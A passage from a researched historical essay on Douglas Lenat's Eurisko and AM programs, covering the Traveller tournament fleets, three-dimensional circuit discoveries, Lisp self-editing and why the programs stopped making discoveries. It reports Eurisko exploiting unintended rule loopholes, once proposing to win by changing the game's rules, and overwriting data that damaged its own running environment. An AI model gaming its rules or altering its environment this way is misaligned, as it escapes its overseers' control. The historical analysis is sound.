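In the first exchange, the conventional fleet's 20 ships sank 15 of Eurisko's 96, while Eurisko's fleet sank 5. That is 0.75 sinkings per conventional ship and about 0.05 per Eurisko ship, so a conventional ship was about 14 times as deadly. But the conventional fleet lost a quarter of its ships, while Eurisko lost less than a sixth. Because each fleet's firepower fell with its numbers, the conventional fleet grew weaker relative to Eurisko's with each exchange.

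In *CT Only*, a forum thread where players tried to reconstruct the tournaments, a poster named Pete attributed Eurisko's wins to Lanchester's law, a model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. If every ship can fire at any enemy ship, a fleet's strength is the kill rate of one ship times the square of the number of ships. The number is squared because doubling it doubles both the fleet's fire and the number of ships the enemy has to destroy.

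Lenat's paper does not include the calculation, but his figures for the first exchange are enough to do it:

- Conventional fleet: 0.75 × 20² = 300
- Eurisko's fleet: (5/96) × 96² = 480

If the kill rates stay constant, the model predicts that 11 conventional ships and 70 of Eurisko's survive the second exchange, as Lenat reported. After the fourth, it predicts 4 and 56, but Lenat reported 1 and 46. Both sides lost ships faster towards the end, possibly because earlier hits had weakened the survivors.

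Lenat's figures are also rough because he counted all 96 ships in the exchange, although he wrote that the specialist ships could stay out of the front line in a battle like this. If only the 75 main ships fired, Eurisko's strength comes to (5/75) × 75² = 375, still more than 300.

### The unhittable lifeboat

The Wasp, or lifeboat, came from an accident in a simulated battle. One side had a terrible fleet that included a tiny, very agile ship. The other side destroyed everything else but could not hit this ship with any of its weapons, so it could never finish the battle. A general rule then led Eurisko to look for a ship that could destroy the lifeboat. It eventually found the Queller, which had slow engines, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because, although it was easy to aim, it did nothing to heavy armour.

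Lenat's 1983 paper doesn't make clear who saw the lifeboat's value. But in the 1982 article, Lenat and colleagues wrote that Lenat noticed the lifeboat one morning while looking through the night's results, that Eurisko had not fully appreciated it, and that they "made sure" to include one in the tournament fleet.

Eurisko won the 1981 final because of its lifeboat. The opponent's fleet resembled Eurisko's, with heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility, but it had no very agile ships and nothing that could hit one. The rules allowed players to withdraw damaged ships and repair them. Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko began to lose, he would leave only the lifeboat in the front line, repair everything else and in effect restart the battle, as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered before either side had fired.

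The runner-up had also arrived at heavily armoured ships with small weapons, though in a less extreme form. Nothing suggests that this player had a program like Eurisko, so a person who knew the game well could probably have found the main idea. Eurisko's clearest advantage in the final was the lifeboat, and according to the 1982 account, a person had to recognize that advantage.

Most of the earlier opponents had also given up quickly. The second resigned without firing, and the next few after one or two exchanges. Both counts of the opponents come from Lenat, and they conflict. In the 1982 article the fleet wins "seven consecutive battles", while the 1983 paper describes a six-round knockout tournament. Six is more likely, because the 1983 paper sets out the format and the winner of a knockout fights once per round.

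Lenat's 1981 title came from one of three national Trillion Credit Squadron contests held that year, according to the blogger Geordie an Exiled FoG (2025) in *Note to Self*. Each contest had a different winner, and there was no play-off. Lenat won at Origins, a games convention held that year in San Mateo, California. The blogger thought Lenat's fleet would have beaten those of the other two winners, which were conventional.

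### The second win

The directors changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, which made the lifeboat almost useless, and many of Eurisko's best designs became illegal or ineffective.

Eurisko had already faced new rules that February, when the organizers of a regional tournament announced a dozen changes only a couple of days in advance. They limited battles to 40 exchanges of fire and awarded victory by the monetary value of the damage. Eurisko designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defences. Lenat entered 40 of them and sent out one per exchange. The enemy sank each one, but the fleet won. Most of a normal ship's cost was in its defences, so these ships were cheap to lose and could do more damage than they cost.

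Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for the national tournament came out only about a week beforehand. That would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet in 1981, but this time Eurisko could start with the general heuristics from the year before. Using the "nearly extreme" heuristic, it quickly designed a ship with almost no defences, which became an important part of the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour, unlike the slow, heavily armoured ships of 1981. Experienced players jeered at this fleet too, but the opponent in the final again resigned without firing. Lenat credited the ships designed purely for attack.

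When the rules changed in 1982, the fleets changed almost completely, but the general heuristics remained useful. This is the best evidence from Traveller that Eurisko had found better rules for finding designs, as well as better designs. It is harder to determine how much time the heuristics saved, because Lenat also had a working simulator and a year's experience of the game by then, and he reported no run under the new rules without the old heuristics.

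It is also unclear whether the 1982 fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. According to Gladwell's article, the new rules considered the whole fleet's agility, so Eurisko had damaged ships sink themselves to bring the average back up. Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention this tactic. Players in the *CT Only* thread found no rule for scuttling a ship in the printed books, and Pete guessed that a referee had allowed it on the day. The tactic would make sense for a fleet that relied on speed, but the players could not find a list of the 1982 fleet. The only evidence for the tactic is Lenat's recollection, which may be correct, but he misdescribed the 1981 fleet in the same interview.

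In his 1983 paper, Lenat looked forward to a third tournament under another new set of rules, but he did not enter it. He told Johnson that the organizers had asked him to stay away and had said they would end the tournaments if he won again.

### How much of the win was Eurisko's?

After every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through Eurisko's results. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He therefore divided the credit for winning "about 60/40%" in his own favour, and added that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

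These percentages are Lenat's judgement, and he did not say how he reached them. He credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognizing the importance of most of them. He credited himself with recognizing the rest and with catching errors that would have wasted huge amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them. The 1982 article describes a smaller role for him, limited to "a quick glance" each morning and an occasional extra reward. Still, removing bad rules every morning raises the success rate of everything that follows. Lenat also supplied the units, the starting fleet and the possible kinds of change, and he did all the talking at the tournament.

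Sceptics would give Eurisko much less than 40% of the credit. They argue it may have been little more than a fast simulator, with Lenat doing the real evaluation. The outcome of a Traveller battle depends mostly on the fleets, so anyone who could simulate thousands of battles had a great advantage over people working by hand. On this view, the wins are better evidence about the game than about Eurisko's heuristics. Some sceptics doubt the whole story, because for decades Lenat did not let others examine the code.

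The fleet list resolves only the most extreme of these doubts. Mark Clark, one of the players in the 1995 discussion, looked up the magazine and found that it called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer. The list confirms that an unusual fleet won and matches Lenat's description of the main ships, but it doesn't show how he designed them. The name of the main class, Eurisko, at least shows that he already associated the fleet with the program. The 1982 article appeared about a year after the first win, when the organizers and the defeated players could easily have contradicted it. But both that article and Johnson's report rely on Lenat for what happened inside the program.

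The evidence is strong that Lenat's fleets won, fairly good that he used Eurisko to design them, and weak that its heuristics improved on what the simulator could have done without them. To test what the heuristics added, someone would have to run a simpler search that makes random changes to the same starting fleet and keeps the winners, with the same simulator, computing time and help from Lenat. His account includes no such comparison. He argued that random sampling was unlikely to succeed because there were too many possible fleets, but that argument applies to drawing whole fleets at random. A search that makes small changes to a good fleet might do much better.

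### Loopholes in the rules

Lenat thought that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes", places where the rules interacted in ways the game's designers had not foreseen, rather than anything important about naval warfare. One loophole came from the rule that a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people on board, so it had no effect on the ship.

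No ship on the 1981 list has a crew of 101, but the main class may use the same trick. It has a crew of 131, and the list also includes 35 marines. If the 131 includes the marines, the other 96 people run the ship, and a first hit would still leave enough people to do so.

Lenat saw nothing wrong with winning through loopholes, since he had set out to win the tournament. He thought the unrealistic rules had helped Eurisko. Most players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, so they produced the reasonable fleets the game's designers expected and left much of the search space unexplored. Eurisko had no common sense about warfare, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

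Loopholes were useful here because the tournament used the same rules as the simulator, so a fleet that exploited a flaw in the simulated game could exploit it in the real one. In engineering, however, a design that relies on an error in the simulator will fail when someone builds it.

Some of the fleet's success would have carried over poorly even to a longer game of Traveller, because of how the ships carried fuel. The 1981 rules required a fleet to be able to travel between stars. Lenat's ships met this requirement with drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. Players still disagree about whether this was fair, and some in the *CT Only* thread believe the idea was Lenat's and not Eurisko's. Kenneth Hagler pointed out in the 1995 discussion that none of the ships could leave without these tanks. In a longer campaign, he wrote, an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw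 to a safe distance and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of fuel.

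## What did Eurisko find in circuit design, mathematics and programming?

About two weeks after Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 Traveller tournament, Lenat started using the program to design electronic circuits. He made the program's unit for the set of all devices by copying and editing its unit for the set of all ships. Circuits were in one respect a harder test than the game, because a circuit has to work in silicon as well as in a simulator. Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who had made the first few three-dimensional chips, and William Sutherland, who knew both electronics and artificial intelligence.

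### High-rise chips

A transistor on a digital chip is a switch. The voltage on a piece of metal, called the gate, determines whether current can flow through the silicon next to it. An ordinary chip has a single layer of transistors on the surface of a silicon crystal, and Gibbons's process added more layers on top. As Lenat and colleagues described it, he coated a finished chip with a "frost" of silicon that had no crystal structure, then melted the frost with a scanning laser so that it recrystallized. He doped the new silicon (added traces of other elements that help it conduct), laid down insulating oxide and metal, and repeated the process.

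In a chip like this, one piece of metal can control both a transistor above it and another below. Gibbons and a colleague had used this in 1980 to build a compact inverter, a circuit that turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. But the chips had only a few layers, mainly because nobody had designs that made more layers worthwhile. The few people in the field were borrowing rules of thumb from flat chips, where the trade-offs are different. Lenat therefore had no expert heuristics to write down, and he hoped Eurisko would discover some.

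### Known devices from charge carriers

In the first experiment, Eurisko put regions of doped and undoped silicon next to each other, applied electric fields and worked out how charge would move. Doped silicon is either n-type, which conducts through electrons, or p-type, which conducts through holes (missing electrons that act like positive charges). Six days after Lenat created the first circuit units, Eurisko placed a p region between two n regions and applied two fields at right angles. This is more or less a MOSFET, the standard transistor in digital chips. Eurisko also re-created the junction diode and the bipolar transistor.

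These results are weak evidence of Eurisko's ability to discover things. The three men had worked out this level largely by hand and had chosen components and operations that would let the program generate and recognize familiar devices. These devices were therefore short expressions in its language and easy to find.

As in its other domains, Eurisko divided slots that got too full, such as the one for a device's terminals. Lenat and colleagues also credited the program with inventing a slot called IfSimulating, after many heuristics turned out to test whether the current task was a simulation. But Lenat's 1983 paper lists IfSimulating among the 146 units he had added by hand for Traveller, before the circuit work began, so at least one of the improvements credited to the program may have been his.

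Eurisko would have needed many more equations from physics, and rules for when to use them, to get beyond known devices. Gibbons soon decided the team was working at too low a level. They considered recording only which parts of a circuit connect to which, but this allowed too many designs that nobody could build.

### Exhaustive search over tiles

They settled on a level in between. A device was now a block of equal cubes, or tiles, of five kinds: n-doped silicon, p-doped silicon, nearly undoped silicon (called channel), metal and insulator. Layers of silicon tiles alternated with layers of metal and insulator. Every channel tile had a thin coat of oxide above and below, which insulated it from the metal. Two rules covered the switching:

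- If a channel tile lies between two n tiles, and metal above or below it is at a high voltage, the n tiles connect.
- If a channel tile lies between two p tiles, and metal above or below it is at a low voltage, the p tiles connect.

The same channel tile can serve in both rules because nearly undoped silicon can carry either electrons or holes, depending on its neighbours.

For each block, Eurisko first found the permanent connections and the switches. It then chose inputs and outputs, simulated every combination of high and low inputs, and compared the block's behaviour with functions it already had, such as AND or a memory cell. A block scored well if, for example, it did the same job as a known device in less space or time.

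Without heuristics to guide it, Eurisko made a new block of 3 × 3 × 3 tiles every 0.9 seconds. If each of the 27 positions can hold any of three kinds of tile, there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, possible blocks. At that rate, one machine would need more than 200,000 years to try them all. The team ran this search for about a month on several computers, using thousands of hours of processor time, and found few useful designs.

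The best known of them was a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The team found Eurisko's designs hard to picture, so they bought coloured ceramic shower tiles and built models. The model showed that the flip-flop would not work as drawn on an ordinary chip. While modifying its own code, Eurisko had introduced a bug into the check on where a block ended, so the simulator treated the left edge, turned upside down, as the neighbour of the right edge. A strip joined in this way is a Möbius strip. If someone gave the device a half twist and fused its ends, it would store a bit with far fewer regions than a standard memory cell, but it was not worth manufacturing with the methods of the time.

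### The symmetry rule and the NAND/OR device

For the third experiment, the team kept the tiles and let Eurisko use about a hundred heuristics. Many were general rules from its other domains, such as looking at extreme cases or making a structure more symmetric. Each block now took about 30 seconds, but the team judged six of the first twelve exceptionally valuable, and all six came from the symmetry rule.

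The rule started with an ordinary switch, which has n tiles on either side of a channel tile and metal above it. Lenat and colleagues described the results in roughly this order:

1. The same switch with metal below the channel tile as well. The n tiles connect if either piece of metal is high, which computes OR.
2. The same arrangement with p tiles. They connect unless both pieces of metal are high, which computes NAND.
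3. One piece of metal with an n switch above it and another below. This saves metal wherever two switches share a control signal.
4. One piece of metal with a p switch above it and an n switch below. Gibbons had already built his 1980 inverter from this.
5. One channel tile with n tiles on two opposite sides, p tiles on the other two, and metal above. A high voltage connects the n tiles and a low voltage connects the p tiles.
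6. The fifth design with a second piece of metal below the channel tile.

The sixth design, which the team named the JMOS cross, computes OR and NAND at the same time. Its two pieces of metal are the inputs, and a high voltage stands for 1. One n tile and one p tile stay at 1, and the tiles opposite them are the outputs. Each output is 1 when it connects to the tile opposite it.

| Upper metal | Lower metal | n tiles (OR) | p tiles (NAND) |
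|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not connected | Connected |
| 0 | 1 | Connected | Connected |
| 1 | 0 | Connected | Connected |
| 1 | 1 | Connected | Not connected |

In the middle two rows, electrons flow between the n tiles and holes flow between the p tiles, at right angles through the same thin piece of silicon. Before seeing the design, the team had found it very unintuitive that this was possible. A single cross needs seven tiles, but in a large array neighbouring crosses share tiles, so each needs an average of four, one each of metal, channel, n and p.

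In April 1982 Gibbons fabricated the crosses in his laboratory. The device therefore did not depend on a quirk of the simulator, which makes it better evidence than the fleets.

Eurisko's share of the credit is less clear. People chose the tiles, and the 1982 article leaves open whether Lenat or the program wrote the symmetry rule. Gibbons had found one of the six devices on his own. The others added only a few tiles to simpler devices, so a short program that only made known devices more symmetric might have found them too. The team did not report trying such a program, and they did not trace any of the six devices to a heuristic that Eurisko had learned from circuits. The devices are examples of the weakest kind of self-improvement, which is producing better designs.

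The project also produced a few design rules. One was to run wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. Another was, where two switches share a control signal, to replace them with a single piece of metal between them, as Gibbons's inverter already did. Across all its domains, most of Eurisko's successful new heuristics changed the conditions under which a rule applied, and very few changed what the rule did.

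### Yield, cost and use

The team concluded that heuristics "appear to be necessary and sufficient" for finding such devices efficiently. Their numbers support this less strongly than the wording suggests, because they reported several different hit rates. In the table below, the last column is the time per candidate divided by the hit rate, and the last row assumes that a candidate still took 30 seconds.

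| Search | Reported hit rate | Time per candidate | Time per useful device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heuristics (1982) | Below 1 in a billion | 0.9 seconds | Over 28 years |
| Without heuristics (same article) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| With heuristics (1982) | 1 in 10 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Plausible candidates (1983) | 1 in 500 | 30 seconds | About 4 hours |

The first rate cannot have been measured, because a billion candidates at 0.9 seconds each would take 250,000 hours, and the team used only thousands. The second and third rates imply that heuristics made the search about 30 times as efficient. But if the second and fourth rates are both right, the heuristics raised the hit rate twentyfold while making each candidate take 33 times as long, so they saved no time.

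The rates may not be comparable, since the authors variously called the devices "good", "valuable" and "interesting". The yield may also have fallen as the work went on. The symmetry rule began with the most useful device in the field, and its first dozen results probably included the easiest discoveries.

The circuit work was expensive. Lenat put it at ten times the processor time of the fleet search, which means more than 10,000 hours.

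The published accounts contain no evidence that any manufacturer used the devices. Lenat's papers report only the fabrication in Gibbons's laboratory. A year later, in *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, Stefik and de Kleer retold the experiments and called the devices novel, but mentioned no product or company planning one. They worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had provided computers for Eurisko, so their article is not an independent check. They thought the program's success pointed to a partnership in which a designer supplies heuristics and a computer proposes devices, and they considered the design of large circuits a distant possibility.

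### Mathematics

In mathematics, Eurisko started from the same set theory as AM and reproduced many of AM's results. Lenat reported that with about 200 mathematical concepts in the system, Eurisko considered another 1,000 in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. The new concepts included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot.

About half of Eurisko's time went into useful concepts, a quarter into awful ones and a quarter into attempts at new heuristics and slots. If that split held for the full 500 hours, each of the 18 new heuristics and slots took about seven hours and each of the other 182 concepts took about two, including time lost on failures. This difference is smaller than the tenfold one Lenat had estimated for heuristics, but the calculation is rough and counts slots together with heuristics.

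One new heuristic was that if you need an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this after multiplication proved fast and its inverse, listing every way to factor a number, proved slow. The advice is sound but not particularly about numbers, and none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that great mathematicians might have left little for a shallow search to find, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly. He also tidied up many of the concepts by hand, for instance replacing a valid but slow factoring procedure with a fast one.

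### Programming in Lisp

Eurisko had units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect it ran in, and for about half of its own functions. One of the Interlisp functions, EQ, checks whether two things are the same object in memory. Another, EQUAL, checks whether they have the same contents, so two copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ.

Eurisko correctly conjectured from examples that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested trying EQ first whenever the program needed EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this saved time, because a bug in his version of Lisp, Interlisp-D, made EQUAL much slower than EQ on identical objects. The bug was fixed immediately, so this small discovery also helped people who had nothing to do with Eurisko.

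Eurisko also used the conjecture to edit its own code. Replacing EQUAL with EQ usually caused a bug, and the opposite change was usually useless, but some edits were improvements. Lenat did not say how many, or how much faster they made the program. Eurisko also arrived at the concept of a Lisp atom, a basic item such as a symbol, by studying what can be EQUAL without being EQ. It then began overwriting data attached to atoms, which damaged the environment it was running in, and Lenat found this hard to prevent.

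As with heuristics, Eurisko succeeded only with functions that already had units, so it could improve only the parts of its own code that people had prepared for editing.

### Simulated evolution

Eurisko also worked on a simulation in which animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. It looked for changes that occurred together in successful animals. If an improved animal had changes in both X and Y, later mutations of X became more likely to alter Y too. For example, a mutation that made an animal worse at fighting might also make it more sensitive to nearby predators. With such rules, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears.

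Lenat reported that the simulated animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quite rapidly under heuristics. This is a direct case of a program improving its own variation operator, and the Traveller work had no such comparison. However, his 1983 paper gave no numbers for it. The heuristics are also useful only if the simulator repeatedly rewards the same combinations of changes.

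### Which domains suit discovery

From these mixed results, Lenat drew up conditions that make a field suitable for automated discovery. One was that the field should be little explored. In an old field, people have already found the easy results and developed a notation that suits them, so a program given that notation starts with much of the work done. Lenat now thought that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had given the program bags, the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

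The program must also be able to run experiments, directly or in simulation. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, is almost unexplored but fails this condition. The search space should be too large for a person to search exhaustively, but not so large that heuristics fail too. The field should also be rich in heuristics and have no good exact procedure. Propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words like "and" and "or", is a poor choice because few heuristics apply to it and people already know them. The most suitable fields for learning heuristics would have no human experts, so any useful rule would be new.

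Traveller and three-dimensional circuits met the conditions best, and Lenat counted them as the two areas where Eurisko had found both valuable designs and useful heuristics. But he admitted that using the conditions to explain these results was circular, because he had derived them from the same successes and failures. A simpler explanation for success in a new field is that the program has few earlier results to compete with. Lenat chose three-dimensional circuits again for his next task.

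## Why did AM and Eurisko stop making discoveries?

Lenat changed his mind twice about why AM stopped making discoveries. In 1976 he thought it had run out of suitable heuristics. By 1983 he put more of the blame on the language in which it wrote its concepts, and in 1987 he blamed its lack of general knowledge about the world. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an electronic mailing list on artificial intelligence, Dietterich (1987) set out the three explanations and objected that nobody had tested any of them rigorously. He complained that researchers still did not understand why AM had worked, more than ten years after it was built.

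More than one explanation may be right, because a program can lack several things at once. But they imply different fixes, and Lenat and others tried some of them. Two critics raised the more basic question of whether anyone could explain AM's behaviour from its published description.

### Did the published account match the program?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, argued that much AI research consisted of large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, and used AM as their example. They listed places in Lenat's thesis where his description of the program was incomplete or seemed wrong. The thesis gave AM's rules in informal pseudocode, which led to several misunderstandings among later critics, according to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*.

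Lenat had drafted a reply by October 1982, well before the critique appeared in print. He accepted many of the points and filled in the missing details.

| Critics' point | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| The thesis did not explain how AM handled its rules for suggesting new tasks | They sat in one long list, and AM ran all of them whenever the priority of its top task fell below a certain level |
| Some rules depended on what AM had already tried, which seemed impossible | AM ran the rules for each task twice and kept a detailed trace that the rules could consult |
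| Some headings in the list of rules did not fit the program | Correct; he had filed those rules under other labels in the code |
| The code "blended" rules together | Where several rules did one job, he had often written them as one block, so in this sense AM had about 150 rules and not 243 |
| Some steps relied on obscure "hacks" | These contained knowledge about writing Interlisp code and none about mathematics |

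The last two points matter more than the first three, which are minor. Lenat insisted that he had reported AM's control structure accurately and that the complexity lay inside some of the rules. But he had credited the rules with the discoveries, and some of the 150 blocks were very large. He also said that the obscure steps were central to how AM worked. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, and he now described writing and testing tiny Lisp programs as a fundamental source of its power, but a reader of the thesis would have had difficulty learning how AM did this. The critics were therefore largely right on their main charge. Lenat wrote that he strongly agreed with the moral of their article, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program.

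Lenat and Xerox's John Seely Brown published a reply to the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The reply was mainly about the relation between Lisp and mathematics, which the thesis had not emphasized.

In the mid-1980s Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to rebuild AM from the thesis, which was one way to find out how much the thesis had omitted. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) reported that his prototype reproduced about half of AM's published performance. He also drew on conversations with Lenat and some hours using Eurisko at Xerox. His result makes it unlikely that AM's discoveries were mostly invented in the write-up. The half he did not reproduce may have depended on undocumented steps, or the prototype may have been unfinished. In *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) observed that very little research had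 built on AM and that its behaviour had proved difficult to replicate or extend.

This suggests, though only indirectly, one possible reason why AM stopped making discoveries, which Lenat denied. If the undocumented code happened to suit the route from sets to prime numbers, AM would have done well along that route and badly beyond it.

### New vocabulary for new fields

Lenat and Brown (1983) first presented their explanation in a conference paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. In the longer journal version, they recalled that heuristics had been much harder to learn than mathematics, and explained that Lisp closely fit mathematics but not heuristics.

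Lenat and Brown thought that a program needed a suitable representation for each new field it moved into, according to a passage from their conference paper reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023). They considered this just as serious a problem as making it easier for specialists to enter what they knew, which was the aim of most people who built expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge). They were therefore trying to get Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots as it went.

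Two cases from Eurisko's history suggest that its representation affected what it could discover. Editing operations that had failed on 60-line heuristics began to work after Lenat reduced the pieces being edited to three lines. In circuit design, Eurisko re-created familiar devices when it worked with charge carriers, and found new ones after the team gave it a language of tiles. Neither case is a controlled comparison. Lenat made the first change over several years and published no success rates from before and after it, and in the circuit work the task changed along with the language.

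In both cases, people also supplied the important part of the new vocabulary. Eurisko added some useful kinds of slot by itself, but Lenat never reported that these made later discoveries more frequent, a result this explanation depends on. If Lenat and Brown were right, Eurisko could keep making discoveries in a field until its vocabulary stopped yielding them, and then a person would have to extend it.

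Dietterich thought the representation had little to do with AM's success. He claimed that AM very rarely used the operations that edit Lisp code, so its concepts could have been written in almost any language. He hypothesized that AM's ways of creating concepts led into a space dense with interesting mathematics. A search with no heuristics would then find the same things with only polynomially more computation, meaning that the computation would not multiply with every further step. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had applied a set of operators by brute force and produced addition, multiplication, exponentiation, logarithms and other functions without editing the starting concepts' internal code.

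Haase agreed in part. He calculated that the first definition of multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point and "divisors of" only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes, because these concepts gave it a reason to notice the two functions. Dietterich's list of Shen's results includes neither numbers nor primes.

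How often AM used the editing operations is also an imperfect measure of their importance, because a rarely used operation can still be indispensable. AM reached numbers, its most important discovery, through the test for "same length", which such an edit had produced. Dietterich was still testing his hypothesis when he wrote, and it mainly concerned why AM succeeded. To explain the decline as well, he would have needed to show that interesting concepts become rarer further from the starting point.

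### CANONIZE, a rule that worked once

Haase began by copying Eurisko's design, and concluded from the attempt that such programs stop making discoveries when they cannot build on their own results. In a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) described discovery as a cycle in which a program combines the concepts it has, keeps some of the results and then combines those. The cycle is closed if the procedure that made the new concepts can also work on them.

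Suppose a program has one way of combining any two concepts. Starting from AM's 115 concepts, it could form 115², or 13,225, new definitions. If it can't combine the new definitions, it stops there. If it can, the next round offers about 178 million combinations, so it won't run out of candidates, but it needs heuristics to choose among them.

Many of AM's rules kept the cycle closed. One of them defined a new concept for the overlap when some examples of a concept C were also examples of a concept D. The overlap is a class like C and D, so AM could later apply the rule to it too. Haase credited this rule with the discovery of primes, because AM noticed that some factorizations of numbers were also pairs. Lenat had credited the rule about extreme outputs. Either rule leads to primes, and AM may have used both, but the disagreement shows how hard it was to reconstruct even AM's best-known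 discovery.

CANONIZE, the rule that gave AM its numbers, left the cycle open. It took two tests for comparing things, one more general than the other, and looked for a standard form in which the general test became the strict one. In symbols, given a general test *p* and a strict test *q*, it looked for a function *f* such that

*p*(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *q*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true.

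AM used it as follows:

1. The strict test was equality, which Lenat had supplied. The general test was "same size", which AM had made from it.
2. CANONIZE found a function that replaces every element with the symbol T. The bags (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) are the same size but not equal. Both become (T, T, T), so their standard forms are equal.
3. AM defined the class of all such standard forms, the bags that contain nothing but Ts. Lenat renamed this class "Numbers".
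4. Another rule restricted AM's existing operations to the new class. Pouring (T, T) and (T, T, T) into one bag gives five Ts, which is addition.

All of AM's number theory depended on this step, but AM never used CANONIZE again. Repeating it with the same two tests would have produced nothing new, since two bags of Ts are equal whenever they are the same size. A different pair of tests might have led to more discoveries. If AM had compared numbers by their remainders after division by 3, for example, 1, 4 and 7 would have counted as alike. The standard forms would have been 0, 1 and 2, and adding them would have worked like moving the hand of a three-hour clock, which is modular arithmetic, a large part of number theory.

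Haase found that AM's version of the rule could not have made such a step. Internally, it recognized only a few groupings, which came from simple changes to lists, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering elements. Haase wrote that the rule "obsoleted itself", because it turned varied lists into rows of Ts, in which it could find no further structure.

He also objected that AM had the bag (T, T, T) but had not formed the concept of all bags with three elements. Lenat made that connection when he chose the name "Numbers". Later rules could not examine such groups of bags because AM had never represented them.

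Haase's own program, Cyrano, replaced CANONIZE with a rule that created the groups explicitly. Given the relation "same size" and a list of five elements, it defined the class of all lists with five elements. Operations carried over automatically, so joining two lists became adding two numbers. The new classes were ordinary concepts in Cyrano, so it could in principle apply the rule to them too and form modular numbers, or fractions from pairs of numbers.

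Cyrano showed how to repair the rule, but not that the repair would keep discoveries coming. In 1987 Haase still wrote about these discoveries in the future tense, and he admitted that Cyrano had not advanced far enough for him to learn how to choose among the possible new classes.

Haase's argument explains well why AM moved to a new kind of object only once, but it explains less of the general decline. Of the last 300 concepts AM defined, 271 were poor, so the program was evidently still combining its own results but getting little from them. Haase claimed only that rules like CANONIZE had contributed to AM's failure. He thought that closure kept a program running, but that to keep succeeding it also needed rules that revised other rules, because the old rules would work less well as the vocabulary grew.

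Eurisko had rules of both kinds, and its heuristics could edit heuristics, including the ones they had just made, which closed the cycle. But when it specialized one of its own rules, hardly any of the variants were useful. Haase believed that Lenat had gradually moved towards a solution like Cyrano's, with general rules designed to suit many fields.

### Missing knowledge and the turn to Cyc

Lenat gave his third explanation in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems. Dietterich quoted their conclusion that the ultimate limit on AM and Eurisko was "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", rather than processor time or the need to learn new representations. Lenat and Feigenbaum used "consensus reality" to mean the ordinary facts that people take for granted.

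Eurisko depended on knowledge from people. Lenat wrote 146 units before it could play Traveller, and more before it could design circuits. LessWrong's history of the program describes the need for new concepts and starting heuristics in every field as a severe limit. A person also had to judge the results. Lenat recalled that Eurisko once proposed to win Traveller by changing the rules, and that he steered it back towards practical ideas each morning. He roughly estimated the extent of this kind of help when he divided the credit for the fleet 60/40.

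Lenat told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he had noticed nearly all branches of artificial intelligence "hitting the same brick wall", because their programs lacked common sense. In 1984, at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. According to White_Flame, he originally intended Cyc to supply Eurisko's discovery engine with knowledge.

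Cyc's staff entered facts that no encyclopedia would print. Lenat (1995) gave examples:

- People eat only while they are awake.
- A person's nose is normally visible, while the heart is hidden.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues planned to build this knowledge base over about a decade. He expected it to become a "knowledge pump", according to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would begin to learn for itself by reading texts and carrying out scientific experiments, so discovery would resume from a much larger base.

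The work took far longer. By 2001 it had taken an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. In his slides for *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer* (2018), Lenat called it "more or less done", meaning that a new application would need only slight additions.

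Other people's verdicts on Cyc differ. Liu, in *Cyc*, put the project's total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and found no evidence of general intelligence. He added that the secrecy of Cycorp, Lenat's company, made the system harder to assess. The promised breakthrough in learning never came. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, was kinder and called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it.

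Cyc's failure to begin learning counts against Lenat's forecast that enough hand-entered common sense would lead to further discovery. It is weaker evidence about Eurisko, because Cyc could have had the wrong knowledge, or had it in the wrong form. A direct test would run Eurisko on the same problem with and without Cyc's knowledge, but nobody appears to have published one.

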